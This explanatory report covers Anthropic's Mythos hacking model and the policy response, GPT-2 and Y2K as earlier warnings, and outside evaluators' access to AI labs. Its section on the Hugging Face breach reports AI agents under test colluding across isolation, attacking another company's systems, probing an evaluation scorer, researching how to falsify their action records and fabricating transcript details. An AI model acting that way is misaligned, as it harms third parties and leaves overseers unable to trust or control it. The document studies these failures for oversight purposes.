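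### What turned up in real software

Some evidence from real programs emerged over the next few weeks. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations publicly recorded about 2.4 times as many serious vulnerabilities in April as the 2025 baseline, and 3.6 times as many in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos and other frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks.

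But money could also explain much of the increase. Anthropic had paid for up to $100 million of searching, and OpenAI had a similar programme, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The heavily audited data-transfer program curl was a harder test because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. This result supports the sceptics' doubts about how well Mythos finds flaws, although curl is only one program and may have had few left.

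AISLE later published Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, which claims that the company found three publicly recorded vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system, the same number as Anthropic in the same release cycle. AISLE chose the comparison, and both companies may have had unpublished findings. Still, the result fits Fort's argument about the system around the model. Harnesses made a similar difference to GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC Prize's games.

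Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was a clear advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Mythos may help mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which could help defenders a lot because they have to check every report. LeCun and the other sceptics were therefore right to doubt that finding flaws with AI was new, but the advance in building exploits means they were wrong to dismiss the whole warning.

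### What officials did after the test

UK AISI's first results were already public when finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Concern about Mythos dominated the discussions, although most attendees had expected to focus on the Middle East conflict, private lending and government debt, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, called Mythos "a very serious challenge for all of us". Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, compared it with the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route that the conflict had put at risk. He said everyone knows where the strait is and how large it is, but Mythos was an unknown.

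It is hard to tell whether the test changed anyone's mind. The Financial Times report quotes Anthropic's claims at length and never mentions UK AISI. Senior executives at two European financial firms said they hadn't been able to try the model. "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," one of them said, adding that it was too early to know. The published test couldn't have settled the question for them, because it used a simulated network and they needed to know about their own systems.

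In the United States, Mythos sped up the administration's work on AI policy, according to the Miami Herald. The White House had invited AI executives to watch the president sign an order in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The president signed a nearly identical version on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking skills. A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. This resembles what Anthropic did in April, but adds the government as the first user. The order also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software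 flaws and distributing fixes, and it rules out compulsory licensing.

*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, notes that the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. Under the order, agencies use a classified process to measure how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The government may share results with developers and researchers, but the public may never see a report like UK AISI's.

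Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration went much further when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two newer models from all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had already released both models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the second with stronger safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company responded by shutting off access for every customer. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that many openly available models had the same weakness. UK AISI's published tests couldn't settle this dispute because they measured how well the older Mythos Preview could attack networks and didn't test Fable's safeguards.

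On 26 June the government let a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at first.

In *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the British think tank Chatham House criticises the administration for being unpredictable. The EU, for example, lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. Chatham House also argues that keeping models from foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence that everyone needs in a crisis. This seems its strongest point, because the best public evidence about Mythos had come from a foreign institute. In the administration's defence, it reversed the ban within 18 days, and a government learning about a new danger may have to change course.

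### Why the next case may be harder

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, argue that Mythos was fairly easy to deal with, and that officials who improvised a response this time may not be able to do so again. The companies that controlled important software could use the model privately and repair flaws before attackers found them. They might have needed only a few weeks of warning. That estimate may be optimistic, since Anthropic expected that the defensive work might take years, but a software repair is still much faster to produce than a vaccine.

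The two researchers, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe three harder cases. A model that helps people design biological weapons would require vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and surveillance for new diseases, all of which take a long time to prepare. An open model with dangerous skills could not be recalled, and anyone who had downloaded it could remove its safeguards. The third case is a shortage of computing power that becomes serious only after American companies have sold the chips abroad. It is less like Mythos because it involves no sudden discovery about what a model can do.

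They expect unprepared governments either to overreact or to have no useful options left. They see the danger of overreaction in the June restrictions and in Hassett's suggestion that developers should have to prove models safe before release, as drug companies do with medicines. They argue that people who oppose regulation have their own reason to prepare, because in an emergency those people may lose to security agencies that favour secrecy and central control.

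Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that companies may choose to reveal less. Officials learned about Mythos early because Anthropic told them. If a company finds dangerous biological skills in its next model, its executives may remember what happened to Anthropic in June and say nothing. The government would then lose the time it needed to prepare.

They recommend starting with voluntary reviews by CAISI, the American testing center, and expanding its staff so it can develop tests for open models before an emergency. They think Congress is unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026 and don't want the government to wait for one.

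## GPT-2 and the Y2K bug: warnings followed by no disaster

Some people dismissed Anthropic's warning about Mythos because they remembered an earlier one. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 over fears of misuse, released it in full nine months later, and no disaster followed. Dash (2026), in *Y2K 2.0*, argued that the new danger was serious by comparing it to the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates that many people feared would cripple them on 1 January 2000. That day also passed quietly, but Dash believes this was because experts had repaired the computers in time. A quiet outcome can mean that the threat was never serious or that the preparation worked, and the records of each case give some idea which.

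### What OpenAI said about GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given the start of a story or news article, GPT-2 could continue it coherently for a page or more. OpenAI wrote that it would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses.

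OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment and didn't describe the model as too dangerous to share. It said that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that some other researchers could build the same model. It also reported that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and that, even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text only about half the time.

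Nobody outside the company could check much of this at first. OpenAI chose the published samples by hand and reported no independent test of the full model, though it thanked several outsiders for commenting on drafts of the announcement. In May, MIT Technology Review reports, OpenAI switched to a "staged release", publishing successively larger versions while selected research institutions studied the full one. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

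| 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | Outside access to the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | None announced |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Selected partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Selected partners, including four research organisations |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | Everyone |

### What the later reports found

Outside research mostly supported OpenAI's concerns about what the model could do. In August OpenAI reported a Cornell University study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, so the result reflects what a patient propagandist could do with GPT-2 rather than the quality of its average text. A centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extra training could make the model produce propaganda for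 four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of text from the full GPT-2 model, but thought this rate was too low for the detector to be used alone. If, for example, it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then among 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, it would catch 95 of those but also flag 495 written by people.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had come across people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code for these uses and no actual cases. OpenAI was judging its own warning, though, and it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. Its evidence also came from months when it had released only smaller versions of the model. However, a determined group could probably have obtained a similar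 model without OpenAI's help, since OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version about five times as large.

### "They said this before"

The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous to share* (2019) was more accurate in its text than in its headline. The text explained that OpenAI had feared fake news, spam and disinformation, but the headline presented this uncertain worry as a firm judgment. Sceptics repeated that judgment in 2026, when they said that OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too dangerous as well.

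The two warnings came partly from the same people. Anthropic developed Mythos, and OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2 lists Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic. But in 2019 OpenAI was worried about what people might do with a text generator, whereas in 2026 Anthropic said its model had already found thousands of serious software flaws and could turn them into working attacks.

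The 2019 warning also may not have been wrong. OpenAI gave no date or number to test it against, and that November it still expected misuse to become more likely as the text improved. Dash describes volunteer programmers in 2026 struggling with large numbers of low-quality, AI-written code submissions. This suggests that the worry about easily produced machine-made content was early rather than baseless, though these submissions aren't quite what OpenAI feared.

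A company that has raised a false alarm deserves less trust the next time, so the comparison with GPT-2 was a fair reason for doubt on 7 April 2026, when people had only Anthropic's word. The comparison became much weaker about a week later, when UK AISI published its test of Mythos, because the test's results don't depend on anything OpenAI said in 2019. It remained relevant to the claim about thousands of flaws, which outsiders still couldn't check.

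### The defence that it was a rehearsal

Some people defended OpenAI's caution without claiming that GPT-2 would cause a disaster. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argues that researchers should get used to considering misuse before they publish, because AI will become more powerful. In November, OpenAI gave a similar reason for finishing its staged release even though other groups had already released larger models. It wanted to provide a "test case" for future developers of powerful models.

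OpenAI had already offered a version of this defence in February, when it said it hoped the experiment would serve as a case study. But in November it described its earlier position too favourably by referring to its "original staged release plan". The February announcement contained no stages, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months.

OpenAI's trial of withholding GPT-2 had some effects. OpenAI published a legal agreement that other developers could use to share models privately, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their own text generator. OpenAI took three months to announce access for outside partners in 2019, while Anthropic announced its model and its partners on the same day in 2026. GPT-2 may have had little to do with that change, because security researchers already had a long tradition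 of reporting flaws privately before publishing them. The warning about GPT-2 also made later warnings easier to ridicule, because the model made obvious errors such as describing fires underwater.

### The Y2K fault and its repair

The Y2K bug dates from the 1960s, when computer memory was expensive and programmers saved space by storing years as two digits. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of someone born in 1950. In 1999 a computer could subtract 50 from 99 and get the right age, 49, but in 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. It might then carry on as normal, fill a database with errors or stop working, and it was very hard to predict which. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about two-digit years in 1971, but few people took much notice until the 1990s.

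Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes several related faults. Some personal computers would reset their date to 1 April 1980. Some programs used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Some programmers knew that century years usually aren't leap years but forgot that 2000 was an exception.

Programmers had two main ways to repair the software. They could expand every year to four digits, which was the safest method but required changes to all connected programs and data. Or they could keep two digits and have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This was cheaper, but it only postponed the problem until the chosen range ran out.

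Thomas gives a worldwide Y2K cost of $300 billion to $500 billion, but warns that the evidence for this range is poor. In 1996 companies expected to pay $1 to $2 to repair each line of code, but automated tools later cut this to a few cents.

Official warnings became milder as work on the bug progressed. In February 1999, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, called Y2K "a worldwide collective crisis". Government Executive (1999) reported that by December the International Y2K Cooperation Center, which the United Nations had helped set up, expected many computer errors but only a moderate impact. People who remember Y2K as a failed prediction are usually thinking of the writers who predicted the end of civilisation.

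Some systems did fail. A New York video shop charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. The Pentagon couldn't process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours because of a mistake in its own Y2K repair. Thomas's lecture describes a program, used by nine British hospitals, that miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The program had worked perfectly for ten years, and nobody discovered the problem until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

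### Was the work necessary?

In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted, because countries and firms that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. One British group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks, and the United States and Australia planned to withdraw embassy staff from some countries. Yet these countries had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses that hadn't prepared.

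Quiggin also argues that the evidence was available before 1 January 2000. In Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009), he says that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and that none had serious problems. The consultancy Gartner estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implies about two failures in 2000 for each one in 1999. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. He would have repaired the systems that had to work continuously and fixed the others only if they failed, an approach called "fix on failure".

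Thomas relies on a different kind of evidence, the faults that people found when they set the clocks forward:

- A Swedish nuclear plant's computers failed to recognise the date 1 January 2000 and shut down the reactor.
- At a Chrysler car factory, the security system let nobody in or out.
- Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.
- Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those had faults, which is only about three controllers.

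These tests show directly what would have happened at each site without repairs. But Thomas chose striking examples, and only Kraft's figures show how many systems were sound. Those figures give some support to both sides. More than 99% of the controllers needed no repair, but Kraft couldn't identify the faulty ones without checking, and it would have had to stop any production line whose controller failed.

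Both men have a personal stake in the argument. Thomas led Y2K work for the consultancy Deloitte, and Quiggin had predicted in newspaper columns that little would happen.

The dispute depends heavily on how unprepared Italy was. Thomas quotes an estimate that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how many computers a country has, but half the American rate is still substantial. Thomas adds that late starters benefited from cheaper tools and from software that suppliers had already corrected for earlier customers.

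Quiggin replies that if the danger lay in huge numbers of individual devices, as the official account claimed, repairs in America couldn't have protected Italy. If they could, Australia should have waited for those repairs too. This is a good argument about what Australia should have done, but not every country could have waited, because somebody had to pay for the first repairs.

Two other explanations have less support. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) says that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping with failures. That may be true of poor countries, but Quiggin calls it absurd for Italy. According to Deseret News, Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's Y2K committee, said that embarrassed victims abroad had hidden their problems. Some probably did, but a country can't easily hide a failure of its power grid or banks.

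The two sides agree on some points. Quiggin, writing in *Y2K* twenty-five years after the date, accepts that programmers were right to fix critical systems, and Thomas accepts that consultants and suppliers exaggerated the threat to sell their products. They still disagree about whether the enormous amount of other checking was worthwhile. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk* shows how wasteful it could be in the US Air Force, where one staff member said, "I wasted 10 months of my life." Senior officers refused to accept any risk, partly because they feared lawsuits, and staff had to check refrigerators, sprinklers and a Toyota Land Cruiser.

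Nobody has properly measured how much of the Y2K spending was worthwhile. Quiggin notes that Australia's official report on its programme was 17 pages long and didn't compare costs with benefits. The people who ran the work also had little reason to look for waste.

### How much a quiet outcome can teach

The argument keeps returning to Italy because a quiet outcome alone is weak evidence about whether a threat was real when preparation usually works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threat is real, that a false threat always ends quietly, and that good preparation prevents a real disaster 90% of the time. Out of 100 such threats, 50 are real, and 45 of those end quietly because the preparation worked. The 50 false ones also end quietly. So 45 of the 95 quiet outcomes involve a real threat, which is 47%, only slightly below the original estimate of 50%.

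Now suppose nobody prepares, and a real threat has only a 10% chance of ending quietly. Five real threats and 50 false ones then end quietly, so the chance that the threat was real falls to 5 in 55, or 9%. In general, the chance that the threat was real is

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance before the event that the threat is real, and *q* is the chance that a real threat ends quietly.

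| Preparation | Chance that a real threat ends quietly | Chance that the threat was real, after a quiet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 47% |
| Partial | 50% | 33% |
| Little or none | 10% | 9% |

The United States prepared thoroughly, so its quiet New Year is almost no evidence of how bad Y2K could have been. Nearly all the evidence comes from places that prepared poorly. If Italy did almost nothing, its experience strongly supports Quiggin, but if it was half prepared, the support is much weaker. More countries add less evidence than it might seem, because many used the same corrected software from the same suppliers.

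The Y2K bug was real in the sense that tests had already proved the date fault existed and could stop machines. The quiet outcome in poorly prepared places is evidence against the further claim that failures would spread from one system to another until whole economies stopped, but it can't settle whether Britain was right to repair its missiles.

Withholding the full GPT-2 model was only partial preparation, because from August 2019 anyone could download the half-size version, and readers found its text almost as credible as the full model's (6.72 against 6.91 on a ten-point scale). The quiet months that followed are therefore some evidence against a sudden wave of misuse. But the calculation depends on people being able to tell whether harm occurred, and a convincing fake review, unlike a nuclear reactor shutdown, may never be discovered.

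### Y2K as an argument about AI in 2026

Dash published his essay three days after Anthropic announced Mythos and before UK AISI published its test. He expects that organisations everywhere will have to update their systems at once, as they did before 2000. His history of Y2K leaves out the countries that did little to prepare, but his argument requires only that some important systems had faults worth fixing in advance, which Quiggin accepts.

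His claims about AI are less reliable. He writes that the new models can find "hundreds of times more vulnerabilities" than earlier AI tools. Epoch AI found a much smaller rise in recorded vulnerabilities for April and May, though that is a different measure.

Dash openly admits the biggest differences from Y2K, which are that nobody knows which systems have the faults or when the trouble will start. There are others too:

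| | Y2K | Software flaws that AI finds |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 1 January 2000, with some earlier failures | None |
| Fault | A few known kinds of date error | Many kinds, unknown until someone finds them |
| Repair | Mostly a few standard methods | Different for each flaw |
| Opponent | None | Attackers, who may have similar models |
| How owners can check | Set the clock forward | Search with a capable model, if they can get one |
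| End of the work | Mostly soon after the date | Unclear, as better models may find more flaws |

A forum post also called *Y2K* presents the repair effort as an example for AI safety, and people discussing it stress how easily organisations could test their own systems. A sceptical manager in 1998 could change a date and watch the factory stop. In April 2026 Anthropic's partners could similarly run Mythos on their own software, but most organisations had to take someone else's word for the danger. This is a reason to give more defenders access to such models, although wider access also makes it more likely that an attacker gets one.

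Attackers change the argument for waiting. "Fix on failure" worked for a bus ticket with the wrong date because nobody was trying to make the failure worse and the company could correct it the next day. A hospital can't restore patients' privacy by repairing its software after a thief has copied the records. Late starters in the 1990s lost nothing by waiting for cheaper tools, provided they finished in time, but an organisation that waits now is exposed to attack in the meantime. Dash expects millions of apps and devices will never get updates. Quiggin's advice to start with critical systems still applies, since nobody can repair everything at once.

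Loeb, whose essay doesn't discuss Mythos, uses Y2K to warn that society will come to depend on AI in places people can't see. He thinks talk of AI doomsday distracts people from this more ordinary danger. Official standards in 1968 and 1971 allowed two-digit years for efficiency, and thirty years later people who had never used a computer relied on systems with that fault. Loeb argues that AI is now entering banking, telecommunications and energy in much the same way, so even people who refuse to use it may come to depend on it.

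This comparison doesn't depend on a deadline or a known fault, so the differences in the table weaken it less. But Loeb lists industries that are adopting AI without showing how much would stop working if the AI failed. Y2K is a reason not to assume the worst, because Thomas found that computer systems depended on each other less than people had feared. If a bank's AI failed, its staff could go back to writing letters by hand, but the bank might have no quick replacement for AI that approves payments.

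To find out which situation they are in, organisations would need to list where they use AI, as companies had to list their computer systems in the 1990s. Many of those companies discovered how little they knew about their own systems. Thomas once addressed 60 IT directors from a single large British group, and none was confident that they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors.

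## After the Hugging Face breach: what outside evaluators can see and publish

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Most of what the public knows about why the agents did it comes from OpenAI's records, which outside researchers could read only on terms OpenAI had agreed to. In 1999 a company could look for the Y2K fault by setting its own clocks forward, but outsiders have no similar way to find out what happens inside an AI laboratory.

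### How the public found out

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced a review on 21 July. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that CrowdStrike, a security company, was helping to check what the models had done, and that METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour.

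OpenAI spoke about the incident at Black Hat, a security conference, and published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood published theirs the same day. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype the company never meant to release. According to *OpenAI*, a CyberScoop news story about the report, the behaviour behind the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Tests of the company's public products could not have found this behaviour.

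### What the investigators could see

METR already knew OpenAI's models well. In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. An evaluator can learn a lot from a model alone, as UK AISI did with Mythos, but investigating an incident also requires the company's records.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the new terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free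 computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work.

The investigators were originally going to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. After they raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a much broader set, for a total of about 1,300 transcripts. Until then, they had assumed that "PHASEONE", a word in the agents' messages, was a stage of some joint project, but it was an agent's name. If they had stopped after two days, they would probably have published that mistake.

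They also tested whether the broader set was complete by taking 100 random messages between agents and looking in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI assured them that it hadn't removed anything from the transcripts, and they noticed no sign that it had.

### What the August report added

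About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, these details expanded on what OpenAI had said at Black Hat. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. Some had researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small fabrications.

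The investigators quoted the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI's report hardly does, so readers could judge some of the interpretation themselves. The private version of the investigators' report contained over 100 excerpts. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others.

Wijk and colleagues published their report on the same day as OpenAI's, but they hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job. OpenAI also drew on their findings when it wrote its report, so where the two agree, the agreement may come from the same work rather than independent confirmation.

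### What the investigators could not check

The agreement didn't cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. It also left out a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Decoder reported that in July METR had described a fuller investigation, which would include the causes in training, and acknowledged that it could take weeks or months. The investigators also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

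The amount of material also limited the investigation. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents read them and write summaries, which came to well over a thousand pages. These agents made mistakes that the humans took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. Sol had also taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no case of it lying to them, but said they couldn't rule out that it had done so without their noticing. They also thought they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

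The authors admit in a footnote that they knew their report might make companies less willing to invite outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI appears to have been generous with data once they asked. But readers can't detect any softened wording the way they can see a labeled redaction.

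### Evaluators move in

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for hosting evaluators. Apollo, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, says evaluators have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The behaviour at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development.

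Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data and some details of model design. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, there are three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish.

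OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| Evaluator and host | Access | Limits on what it may publish |
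|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, interviews with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October | Six people with internal tools and company computers | Anthropic may redact only certain categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI, announced November | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
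| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | Nothing on internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information |

Apollo's team also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI connected it to the White House accord and didn't mention the promise.

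Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes harsher critics. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators before the company fired him, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen access over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

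Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. Mother Jones isn't neutral, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessment's terms support much of its criticism. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. But OpenAI doesn't control the conclusions, and Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

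### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's first big publication from inside Anthropic, released on 5 November, shows how much the right to redact matters. METR examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to HeadTopics' *Why a new report on Anthropic automating AI development is alarming researchers*, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

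METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic told them it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. The reason concerns safety as well as commerce, since publishing research methods could speed up the race that the company says it wants to slow.

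METR could disclose that there were redactions and list much of what was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust. Some of the published evidence is weak because it relies on self-reports. Employees using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their productivity, so this estimate needs other evidence to support it. METR had other evidence, including the models' benchmark scores, but outsiders can examine only part of it.

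Under the agreement for this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. This was broader than the redaction categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The investigation took 11 weeks, so it must have begun before the new arrangement, which may explain the difference. The next reports will be a better test of the October terms.

### What the accord promises

In late September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary steps, with no government regulation for now. One step is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. So far the companies have picked these evaluators themselves.

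A company can promise to hire an auditor without committing to act if the auditor finds something bad. Torchbearer Community, a group whose co-founder has criticised the whole system of AI evaluations, argues that even reliable warnings matter only if someone has to act on them, and that no meaningful regulation yet stops a model because of a test result. Under the pilot at OpenAI, Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than sending them only to the team whose work Transluce is assessing, but OpenAI still decides how to respond.

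Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over records, but they are slow and usually do so only after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Money, and the case of FrontierMath

AI testing has had conflicts of interest before. Epoch AI introduced its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, when the best models could solve less than 2% of its problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch AI disclosed only around then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems for it hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

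Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu acknowledged in January 2025 that the organisation should have been more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around o3's launch. He said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders couldn't check.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that the first was dishonest, because the released model was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have allowed more computing power or used better software around the model. People would have found these explanations easier to believe if OpenAI had had no connection with the benchmark.

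Epoch AI's answer was to keep the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. If a model does much worse on those than on the rest, it may have seen the other answers. But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. For a model that can really solve 25% of such problems, the 95% margin of error on its score is about

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 0.12

or 12 percentage points either way. A model that had memorised most of the answers would stand out, but one that had gained five points unfairly probably wouldn't.

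METR avoids this conflict because it takes no payment from AI companies, but a company can still decline to renew METR's access to models, records and free computing. Goodfire has a different conflict. OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion, according to a news report that Mowshowitz cites, and Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

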